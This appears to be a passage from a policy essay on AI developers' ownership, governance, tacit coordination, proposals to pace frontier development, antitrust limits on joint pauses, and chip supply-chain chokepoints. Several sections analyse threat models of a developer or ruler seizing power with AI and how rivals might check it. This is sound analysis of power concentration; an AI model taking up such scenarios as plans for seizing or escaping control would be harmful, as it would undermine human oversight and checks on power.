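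Anthropic has had to disclose more because it prepared to list its shares in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7%, under the prospectus as amended on 17 November. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its convertible notes into shares. Seven technology companies agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares privately. Google and Nvidia account for $10 billion each, and Microsoft is among the other buyers, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*.

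xAI's investors became shareholders in SpaceX when SpaceX bought the company. Nvidia was one of them, having joined xAI's funding round in January 2026. Google had invested in SpaceX in 2015, when it and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10%, so whatever Google has kept is now partly a claim on xAI.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic, after its planned listing | xAI, through SpaceX |
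|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% | under 5% | none known |
| Amazon | up to $50 billion invested | 14.7%, non-voting | none known |
| Google | none known | 13.7%, non-voting | bought SpaceX shares in 2015 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested | under 5%, including $10 billion of new shares | invested in January 2026 |

Rival developers have even more investment funds in common. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Fidelity, BlackRock-affiliated funds and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, among the investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026. Fidelity and MGX also invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and xAI in January 2026, so each has backed all three companies. Altimeter, another backer of OpenAI, put $2 billion into Anthropic in May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Most of these stakes are small. Amazon and Alphabet are the only significant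 shareholders disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus, which does not have to name most investors with less than 5%.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Many investors backed some of those competitors anyway.

### Profits, votes and vetoes

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its power over a developer. An investor may have a claim on profits but no votes, or it may own no shares but have a contract that lets it block a decision.

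Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries no general voting rights. Court filings obtained by the New York Times in March 2025 indicated that Google had neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board and could not own more than 15% of the company. Microsoft has never had a voting seat on OpenAI's board. It gained an observer's seat after the board crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

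Information rights are harder to see from outside. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) drew on internal documents that the agency had the power to demand. It found that Microsoft, through its partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, through theirs with Anthropic, had gained equity, shares of revenue, and rights to consultation and some forms of control and exclusivity. They also had access to sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. A partner with such access to two developers could pass one's plans to the other, or adjust its own plans to both. It might also notice a developer misusing its own models, which an ordinary rival would struggle to do.

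Contracts have given partners some of their strongest powers. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for its 2025 restructuring, and the negotiations took months. The companies' earlier contract had also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, so for several years the partnership kept one of the few companies with enough money and chips from becoming an independent frontier developer. Microsoft said in October 2025 that the new terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with others.

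Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control it. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft likewise accounts for OpenAI as an equity-method investment, the usual treatment when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it.

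These investments have also helped keep developers in business. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI stakes. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and compete, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. A rule against cross-holdings would make developers more independent of one another but might also reduce their number.

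### Why a shared investor might soften competition

Common ownership means that the same investors hold stakes in competing firms. Economists worry about it because a company usually gains partly at its competitors' expense. Suppose a price cut would earn one developer $100 million and cost its two rivals $150 million between them. A shareholder who owns only that developer would want the cut. An investor with 10% of all three would gain $10 million and lose $15 million, so they would prefer no cut. Even without an order from the investor, a manager who wants to please shareholders may leave prices alone if nobody pushes for the cut.

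An investor with unequal stakes in two rivals gains when the one it owns more of takes business from the other. If OpenAI took business worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, an investor with 24% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic would gain $240 million and lose $10 million. Microsoft therefore still has good reason to want OpenAI to win, while Amazon, with its larger share of Anthropic, may want Anthropic to win.

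O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index that takes such holdings into account:

MHHI = Σ_j Σ_k s_j s_k w_jk, where w_jk = (Σ_i γ_ij β_ik) / (Σ_i γ_ij β_ij)

Here s_j and s_k are the market shares of firms j and k in percent, β_ik is investor i's share of firm k's profits, and γ_ij is investor i's share of control over firm j. The weight w_jk is how much the manager of firm j values a dollar of firm k's profit compared with a dollar of firm j's own, so w_jj is 1. If no investor in one firm owns part of another, all the weights on rivals are 0 and the formula gives the ordinary index.

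Three equal firms have an ordinary index of 3,333. Suppose one investor holds 10% of each firm, each firm has its own separate owner with the other 90%, and control is proportional to shares. The weight each firm gives a rival's profit is then 0.1 × 0.1 divided by 0.1² + 0.9², or about 0.012. There are six ways to pair a firm with a rival, and each adds 1,111 × 0.012 points, so the index rises by about 80.

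Now suppose thousands of small shareholders own the other 90% and have no influence. Each firm's manager serves only the 10% investor, who values a dollar of profit equally at all three firms, so every weight becomes 1.

| Who controls each firm | Weight on a rival's profit | Modified index |
|---|---:|---:|
| The owner of 90%; the shared investor has no votes | 0 | 3,333 |
| The owner of 90% and the shared investor, in proportion to their shares | 0.012 | about 3,415 |
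| The shared investor alone | 1 | 10,000 |

The shared investor owns 10% of each firm in every row, yet the index ranges from no effect to the score of a monopoly. Determining whether common ownership matters therefore requires knowing whom the managers obey as well as who the shareholders are.

Google's stake in Anthropic works differently because Google is a competitor as well as an investor. Google cannot vote, so Anthropic's managers have little reason to protect Google's profits. But Google gets back 13.7 cents of each dollar of profit it loses to Anthropic, so it has somewhat less reason to compete for that dollar. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were three equal firms, this one-way interest would add 1,111 × 0.137, or about 152 points, to the modified index.

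Weaker competition would not necessarily mean less research. López and Vives (2019) showed in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* that common ownership can increase research spending when rivals learn much from one another's discoveries, because the shared investor also profits from what the rivals learn. Ideas spread quickly between AI developers, so this could apply to them.

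### Evidence from airlines

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), a study of fares on American air routes from 2001 to 2014. Different airlines compete on different routes, so the modified index can be high on one route and low on another even if the airlines' shareholders stay the same. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu compared changes in each route's index with changes in its fares, and estimated that common ownership had made tickets 3–7% more expensive.

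Fares might have influenced ownership, or something else might have affected both. To address these possibilities, the study also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager. BlackRock did not buy the firm for its airline shares, but the purchase combined two large portfolios that contained them. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal was expected to increase common ownership most.

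In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed the result. The modified index combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to investors. When they separated the two, they found that the index's connection with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017) modeled passengers' demand and airlines' costs and also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

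Studies of other questions are also divided. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) examined breakfast cereals, whose makers have many shareholders in common, and found that prices fit a model of ordinary competition better than one in which managers also care about rivals' profits. But Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found that companies with more common ownership tied executives' pay less closely to performance, which could make managers less inclined to compete even without instructions from investors.

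It is uncertain whether the effect is real. Even if the larger airline estimate is right, a fund that raises fares by 7% is still far from making two airlines follow the same orders, which is the concern here.

### Who controls the developers

The investors Anthropic shares with rival developers will have little formal power over it, because its seven co-founders will keep most of the votes. A company called Founder LLC will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders decide by majority vote how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder will also have about 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings, Financial Express reported, which brings the seven to roughly 61%. Anthropic told investors that the structure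 could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who could replace him.

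It is less clear how far the trust could go against the founders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the founders will largely run the company while their special share lasts. After most of the founders have left, the trust will have more power, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms that make a hostile takeover harder (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

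OpenAI has no comparable founder share. Since October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the company's directors and been able to replace them at any time, although it initially owned only about 26% of the shares. Microsoft owned slightly more but appointed no directors. The foundation's independence from the company is limited, however, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began.

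Founders mostly control the other American developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in Alphabet and Meta but cannot outvote the founders. These companies are close to the row of the worked example in which the shared investor has no votes.

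Founder control keeps the developers independent of common investors but removes an internal check on each company. If Musk or Zuckerberg tried to misuse his company's AI, shareholders could sell their shares or sue but could not vote him out. Anthropic spreads the same power among seven people and a trust, so one founder would need allies. But the seven have worked together for years, and a group that small can still act as a single controller.

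### What Microsoft could do in November 2023

OpenAI's board crisis showed that an investor can have considerable influence without votes. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

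Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees, who held valuable shares in OpenAI.

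Microsoft's offer was credible because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house. But it needed the staff, who wanted Altman back. If they had supported the board, Microsoft could have withheld money or computing power but would have had trouble reversing the board's decision in five days. The episode is therefore good evidence that an investor can help a united workforce defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that an investor can control a developer by itself.

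That same weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Anthropic is also less dependent on any one backer than OpenAI was. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, so an investor would gain little by threatening to withhold the next payment. Its investors could still put pressure on it through the cloud services they provide.

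Automation could make a partner less dependent on a developer's staff. If AI systems did most of the developer's research, a partner with a licence to the models and enough chips to run them would lose little without those employees.

### Softer competition and shared command

An investor with shares in several developers would control them all only if it could make them act against their own leaders' wishes, such as by supplying a ruler with AI that obeys illegal orders. No investor's known shareholdings give it that power over two of the leading developers. Amazon can't vote its Anthropic shares. The shares would generally gain votes if Amazon sold them to an unrelated buyer, but all the ordinary voting shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes.

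Investors who hold stakes in rival developers are more likely to discourage resistance to a takeover than to organise one. Suppose one developer were secretly preparing to seize power and another suspected it. A public accusation would be expensive for the accuser and might wipe out much of the value of the accused. An investor in both would bear part of each loss, and might ask for proof or patience when delay helped the plotters. But investors with broad portfolios would also have a lot to lose if a new ruler could confiscate property at will, so those who took the danger seriously might press for action. Which motive was stronger would depend on how early the investors recognised what was happening.

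Most developers that share investors still make their own decisions, though some may be slower to act against one another. Contracts deserve at least as much attention as shares. The contract clause that kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI is the clearest case so far of a partnership reducing the number of independent developers, and it would not have appeared in a table of shareholdings.

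## Agreements and unspoken coordination between rivals

Developers with different owners can still act together. They might sign an agreement, or each might hold back because it expects the others to respond if it competes harder. Economists call this unspoken restraint tacit coordination. A developer used to either kind of restraint may hesitate to resist a rival, even if no investor has asked it to hold back.

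### Why rivals might hold back without an agreement

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and could together earn a profit of Π each month by charging a high price. If they all charge it, each earns Π/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns nearly Π, but only for a month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the firm values future profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar it expects next month. Keeping the high price is worth (Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + ...), or Π/(n(1 − δ)), and undercutting is worth Π. The firm therefore keeps the high price if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. It rises with the number of firms because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's.

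Slow detection makes undercutting more attractive. If the others take k months to notice, the cheat collects Π for k months, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of firms | δ needed if rivals notice after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

An ordinary company in a stable industry could meet all of these conditions, because a dollar next month is worth almost as much as a dollar today. But δ also reflects the chance that the market will still exist in its present form. If there were a 5% chance each month that a breakthrough would overturn the market, δ could be no higher than 0.95, and five firms that took six months to detect cheating would not meet the condition for coordination.

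An AI developer that cheats might also keep some of its gains. Suppose rivals notice after a month, but the cheat still takes a share s of the total profit afterwards. Coordination can then last only if δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − s). With three firms, no amount of patience is enough once s reaches a third, because the cheat earns at least as much after being caught as it did while coordinating. Secret work on automated research could easily give a developer that large a lasting share, so unspoken restraint on research is unlikely to last.

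Restraint is more plausible where rivals can immediately see a breach and respond, as they can with prices and terms of service. Rivals can also easily monitor a tacit truce on exposing one another's misconduct, because everyone learns at once who made an accusation. Such a truce would weaken competition as a check on concentrated power without affecting customers. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is evidence that no such truce covers all the developers.

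### Laboratory markets with two to five firms

To test how the number of firms affects collusion, economists have had people run imaginary companies. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms in the same set-up. They used Cournot markets, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

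Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. A monopolist would produce 50. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, total output would be about 67 with two firms, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. Economists call this total the Nash level. Firms that together produce less than the Nash level are colluding, whether or not they have agreed to.

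Huck and colleagues found some collusion in groups of two firms. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level, while groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above that level.

Later experiments mostly support the finding that firms collude more when there are fewer of them, but with some conditions. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four to two, when the firms could not communicate. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion in groups of two than in groups of three, also without communication, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers. Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the original result in markets where firms could not punish one another.

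Collusion can also take time to develop. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, following earlier work in which competitive behaviour slowly gave way to collusion. Their two-firm markets became collusive, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. In *24*, an experiment on price competition, larger groups colluded less and had lower average prices. Yet in groups of more than two, the most common price was 24, which a simple model of firms copying one another could explain. Firms may therefore settle on the same behaviour for a while without intending to collude.

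AI has three developers at the frontier and a few close behind, so its number of competitors falls between the numbers at which collusion is common and those at which it is rare. The market does not look collusive so far, since prices have fallen quickly and the lead has often changed hands. But the experiments give less reason for confidence about the future, because AI executives can talk to one another and punish a particular rival, for instance by cutting off its products' access to their models.

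### Public calls for a slower pace

In 2026 AI developers began publicly discussing joint restraint. By late June the Anthropic Institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of an AI designing and building its own successor. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

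More than 1,100 people then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that had circulated among developers' staff. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. The letter warned that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately.

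On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted to gain a year or two for research on keeping AI under control, but did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought companies should voluntarily set standards together until laws were ready, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed the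 same day and promised evaluators the same access, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, was much more modest. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

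None of those commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). President Trump still described AI as a race at the signing, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

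Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

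The proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its frontier-advancing models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

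Hours later, Altman and Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. They argued that humans might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the aims its developers intended. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the proposed limits as flexible. A calendar and records of which models did what work would be enough to check Amodei's limit, but checking OpenAI's would require a reliable way to measure intelligence above the human level.

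### Why one company may be unable to slow down alone

Suppose two developers could each make their models safer by testing them for three more months. If both did so, neither would lose ground, but if only one did, it would fall three months behind, which is longer than most recent leads. Each might therefore skip the extra testing even though both would prefer that everyone did it. Supporters of coordination want to stop this race to the bottom.

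Felstead gives the example of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology and in 2023 asked every laboratory to stop certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its call, but no laboratory paused. Developers face the same problem on a smaller scale when the US government asks to examine their models before release. According to Just Security, a recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day review, and a company willing to allow a longer one might fear falling behind unless its rivals did the same.

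Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone to some extent. Amodei called it "very substantial" for an industry in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is close to the median lead on Epoch's index. However, UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for part of it. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November came before Anthropic announced the delay, so it doesn't show how Google will respond.

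Amodei argues that competition can also create a "Race to the Top". When people choose to work at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account, although OpenAI's eventual agreements gave evaluators less than employee-level access.

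Amodei admits that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a poor bargain, because Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety practices he considers woefully inadequate. The case for coordination is therefore strongest for expensive measures, such as long delays, that companies are unlikely to copy to help them recruit.

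### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models closely resembles one.

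Felstead, who works on antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, doubts that safety would be a reliable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a frontal assault on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A court might view a catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company would risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs could seek three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

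The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem.

| How developers would pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
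| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one firm's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Developers make a formal agreement with one another | Significant; a court could hold it illegal per se |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Companies that watch one another and hold back without agreeing to are much harder to sue. Amodei wrote that he was describing Anthropic's steps in the hope that they would be useful to others. A public announcement like that gives rivals some of the information they need for tacit coordination, without requiring a promise from them.

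Congress has relaxed antitrust rules for some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and damages can be limited to the plaintiff's actual losses. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests extending the act to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with time limits and a transparent review process.

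Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but this often takes months, according to Just Security. Members of the Frontier Model Forum told one another little even about distillation, which the leading American developers have a shared interest in countering. The forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had prevented members from discussing how to do so.

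The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would offer a broader exemption. It covers six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological weapons, theft by China and three other countries, and loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies could share information about these risks and jointly delay developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and, if challenged, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address these risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Supporters of the bill who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute consider abuse highly unlikely.

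In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's November proposals take this approach, which avoids much of the antitrust problem but gives more power to government.

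### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models could not. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps generics off the market.

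The objection has some force. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 50% at one earning $100 million. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

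Amodei answered the charge in an exchange on X with Gavin Baker. He said that California's SB 53, an AI safety law, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. He also said that his preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models, so companies that were catching up, including those with open-weight models, could continue. He argued that this would hurt the leading developers' business and help their challengers.

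If the law slowed only the leaders, it would reduce their lead and make it easier for rivals to check them. A 90-day wait could eliminate most of a four-month lead if the follower kept working at the same speed. But a company would lose the exemption as it approached the frontier, just when it became strong enough to check the leaders. Sacks's concern about small custom models therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A challenger with billions of dollars could probably afford the audits but might still lose time to them.

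Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. His objection matters more for concentrated power than the cost of compliance does. An agency that can delay any developer's next model could restrain a company planning to seize power, or hold back the companies most likely to resist the government.

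### Agreements that leave rivals free to act

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to reduce consumers' welfare, for example through price coordination, exclusion or suppression of innovation. An agreement that passes this test could still make it easier for someone to seize power, and one that fails it could make a seizure harder, depending on what the developers agree about.

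A shared limit on the speed of automated research would mostly help rivals check one another. If it reduced yearly growth in capability from hundredfold to tenfold, a company four months ahead would have 2.2 times its follower's capability instead of 4.6 times. Each company would still decide for itself whom to serve and whether to resist. But the limit needs reliable verification, because otherwise it would slow the companies that complied while one that secretly cheated got further ahead.

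Shared testing could also help rivals and governments learn about a model's dangerous abilities or hidden loyalties earlier, if they saw the results. Using several evaluators and methods would reduce the risk that every company missed the same problem.

Joint delays in releasing models are more dangerous than joint delays in developing them. If developers held models back but continued to improve them internally, the public and trailing developers would fall further behind. The bill of 23 July would cover both kinds of delay, and its supporters hope that delaying releases would hinder distillation. Joint release delays might protect against a foreign attacker, but they would also let a few companies decide together who could use the best AI.

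Agreements on access or permitted uses would weaken the check most directly. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests during the July attack, Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2. If every developer had followed the same rule, including those with open-weight models, it would have had no alternative. A shared list of forbidden uses could also stop a journalist or auditor from using one company's model to investigate another. Developers may have good reasons to forbid help with biological weapons, but a broader list gives whoever writes it more power over everyone who needs AI.

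An agreement to refuse could be valuable, however, if a ruler wants AI to carry out illegal orders. In the earlier example, five developers deciding independently all refused only 17% of the time. If they made one binding decision with the same 0.7 probability of refusal, all five would refuse 70% of the time. Antitrust law could hinder this kind of agreement too, because it can treat a joint refusal to deal as a boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers had broken the law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the government raised their fees. Developers refusing to help with illegal orders would have a much better justification, but their lawyers might still advise each company to decide alone.

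OpenAI has long promised a more drastic form of cooperation in its charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise might violate the Sherman Act, and notes that the charter does not define which projects would qualify. If OpenAI kept the promise, the leader would gain the help of a strong rival, and there would be one fewer independent developer to resist if the leader misused its position.

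## Suppliers of chips and computing power that all developers depend on

Developers that have no agreements with one another still buy from the same few suppliers. If one of those suppliers could disable them all, the fourth premise would fail. Several stages of the supply chain are chokepoints, with so few providers that one of them can hold back everyone downstream.

### From lithography machines to data centres

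Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips. Factories called foundries then make the chips on silicon wafers, using light to print the circuits layer by layer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. These machines cost up to $200 million each, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly. The finished chips go into data centres, and cloud providers such as Amazon rent them to developers that do not own enough.

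Akimitsu scores the concentration of each stage on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of firms' squared market shares. He counts small firms that his sources do not name in the size of the market but leaves them out of this sum, so his scores are slightly too low. The error is small for packaging, where TSMC's 90% share gives a score of 8,100. If a single rival held the other 10%, the score would be only 8,200. He also grades how directly each figure measures what he wants to know. Cloud revenue, for instance, is only a proxy for computing capacity.

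| Stage | Largest supplier's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms | Rough time to replace the largest supplier |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 | ten years or more |
| Contract chipmaking, all types | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 | 1.9 | three to five years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | one to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | two to three years |
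| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86% | at least 7,400 | 1.4 or fewer | months with an existing chip, two to three years with a new one |
| Cloud services | top three, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 | weeks if others have spare capacity, otherwise up to two years |

The score for contract chipmaking uses market shares for the second quarter of 2026 from the research firm TrendForce, reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The score for chip design is the square of Nvidia's share alone. The replacement times are guesses based on past projects. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built faster, but electricity may hold them back. Akimitsu reports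 that a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

TSMC's 72.5% share includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, so it understates TSMC's position in AI. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors at 92%, but he cites a 2021 study that predates the opening of the Arizona factory. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Samsung, the most obvious alternative, fell from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026.

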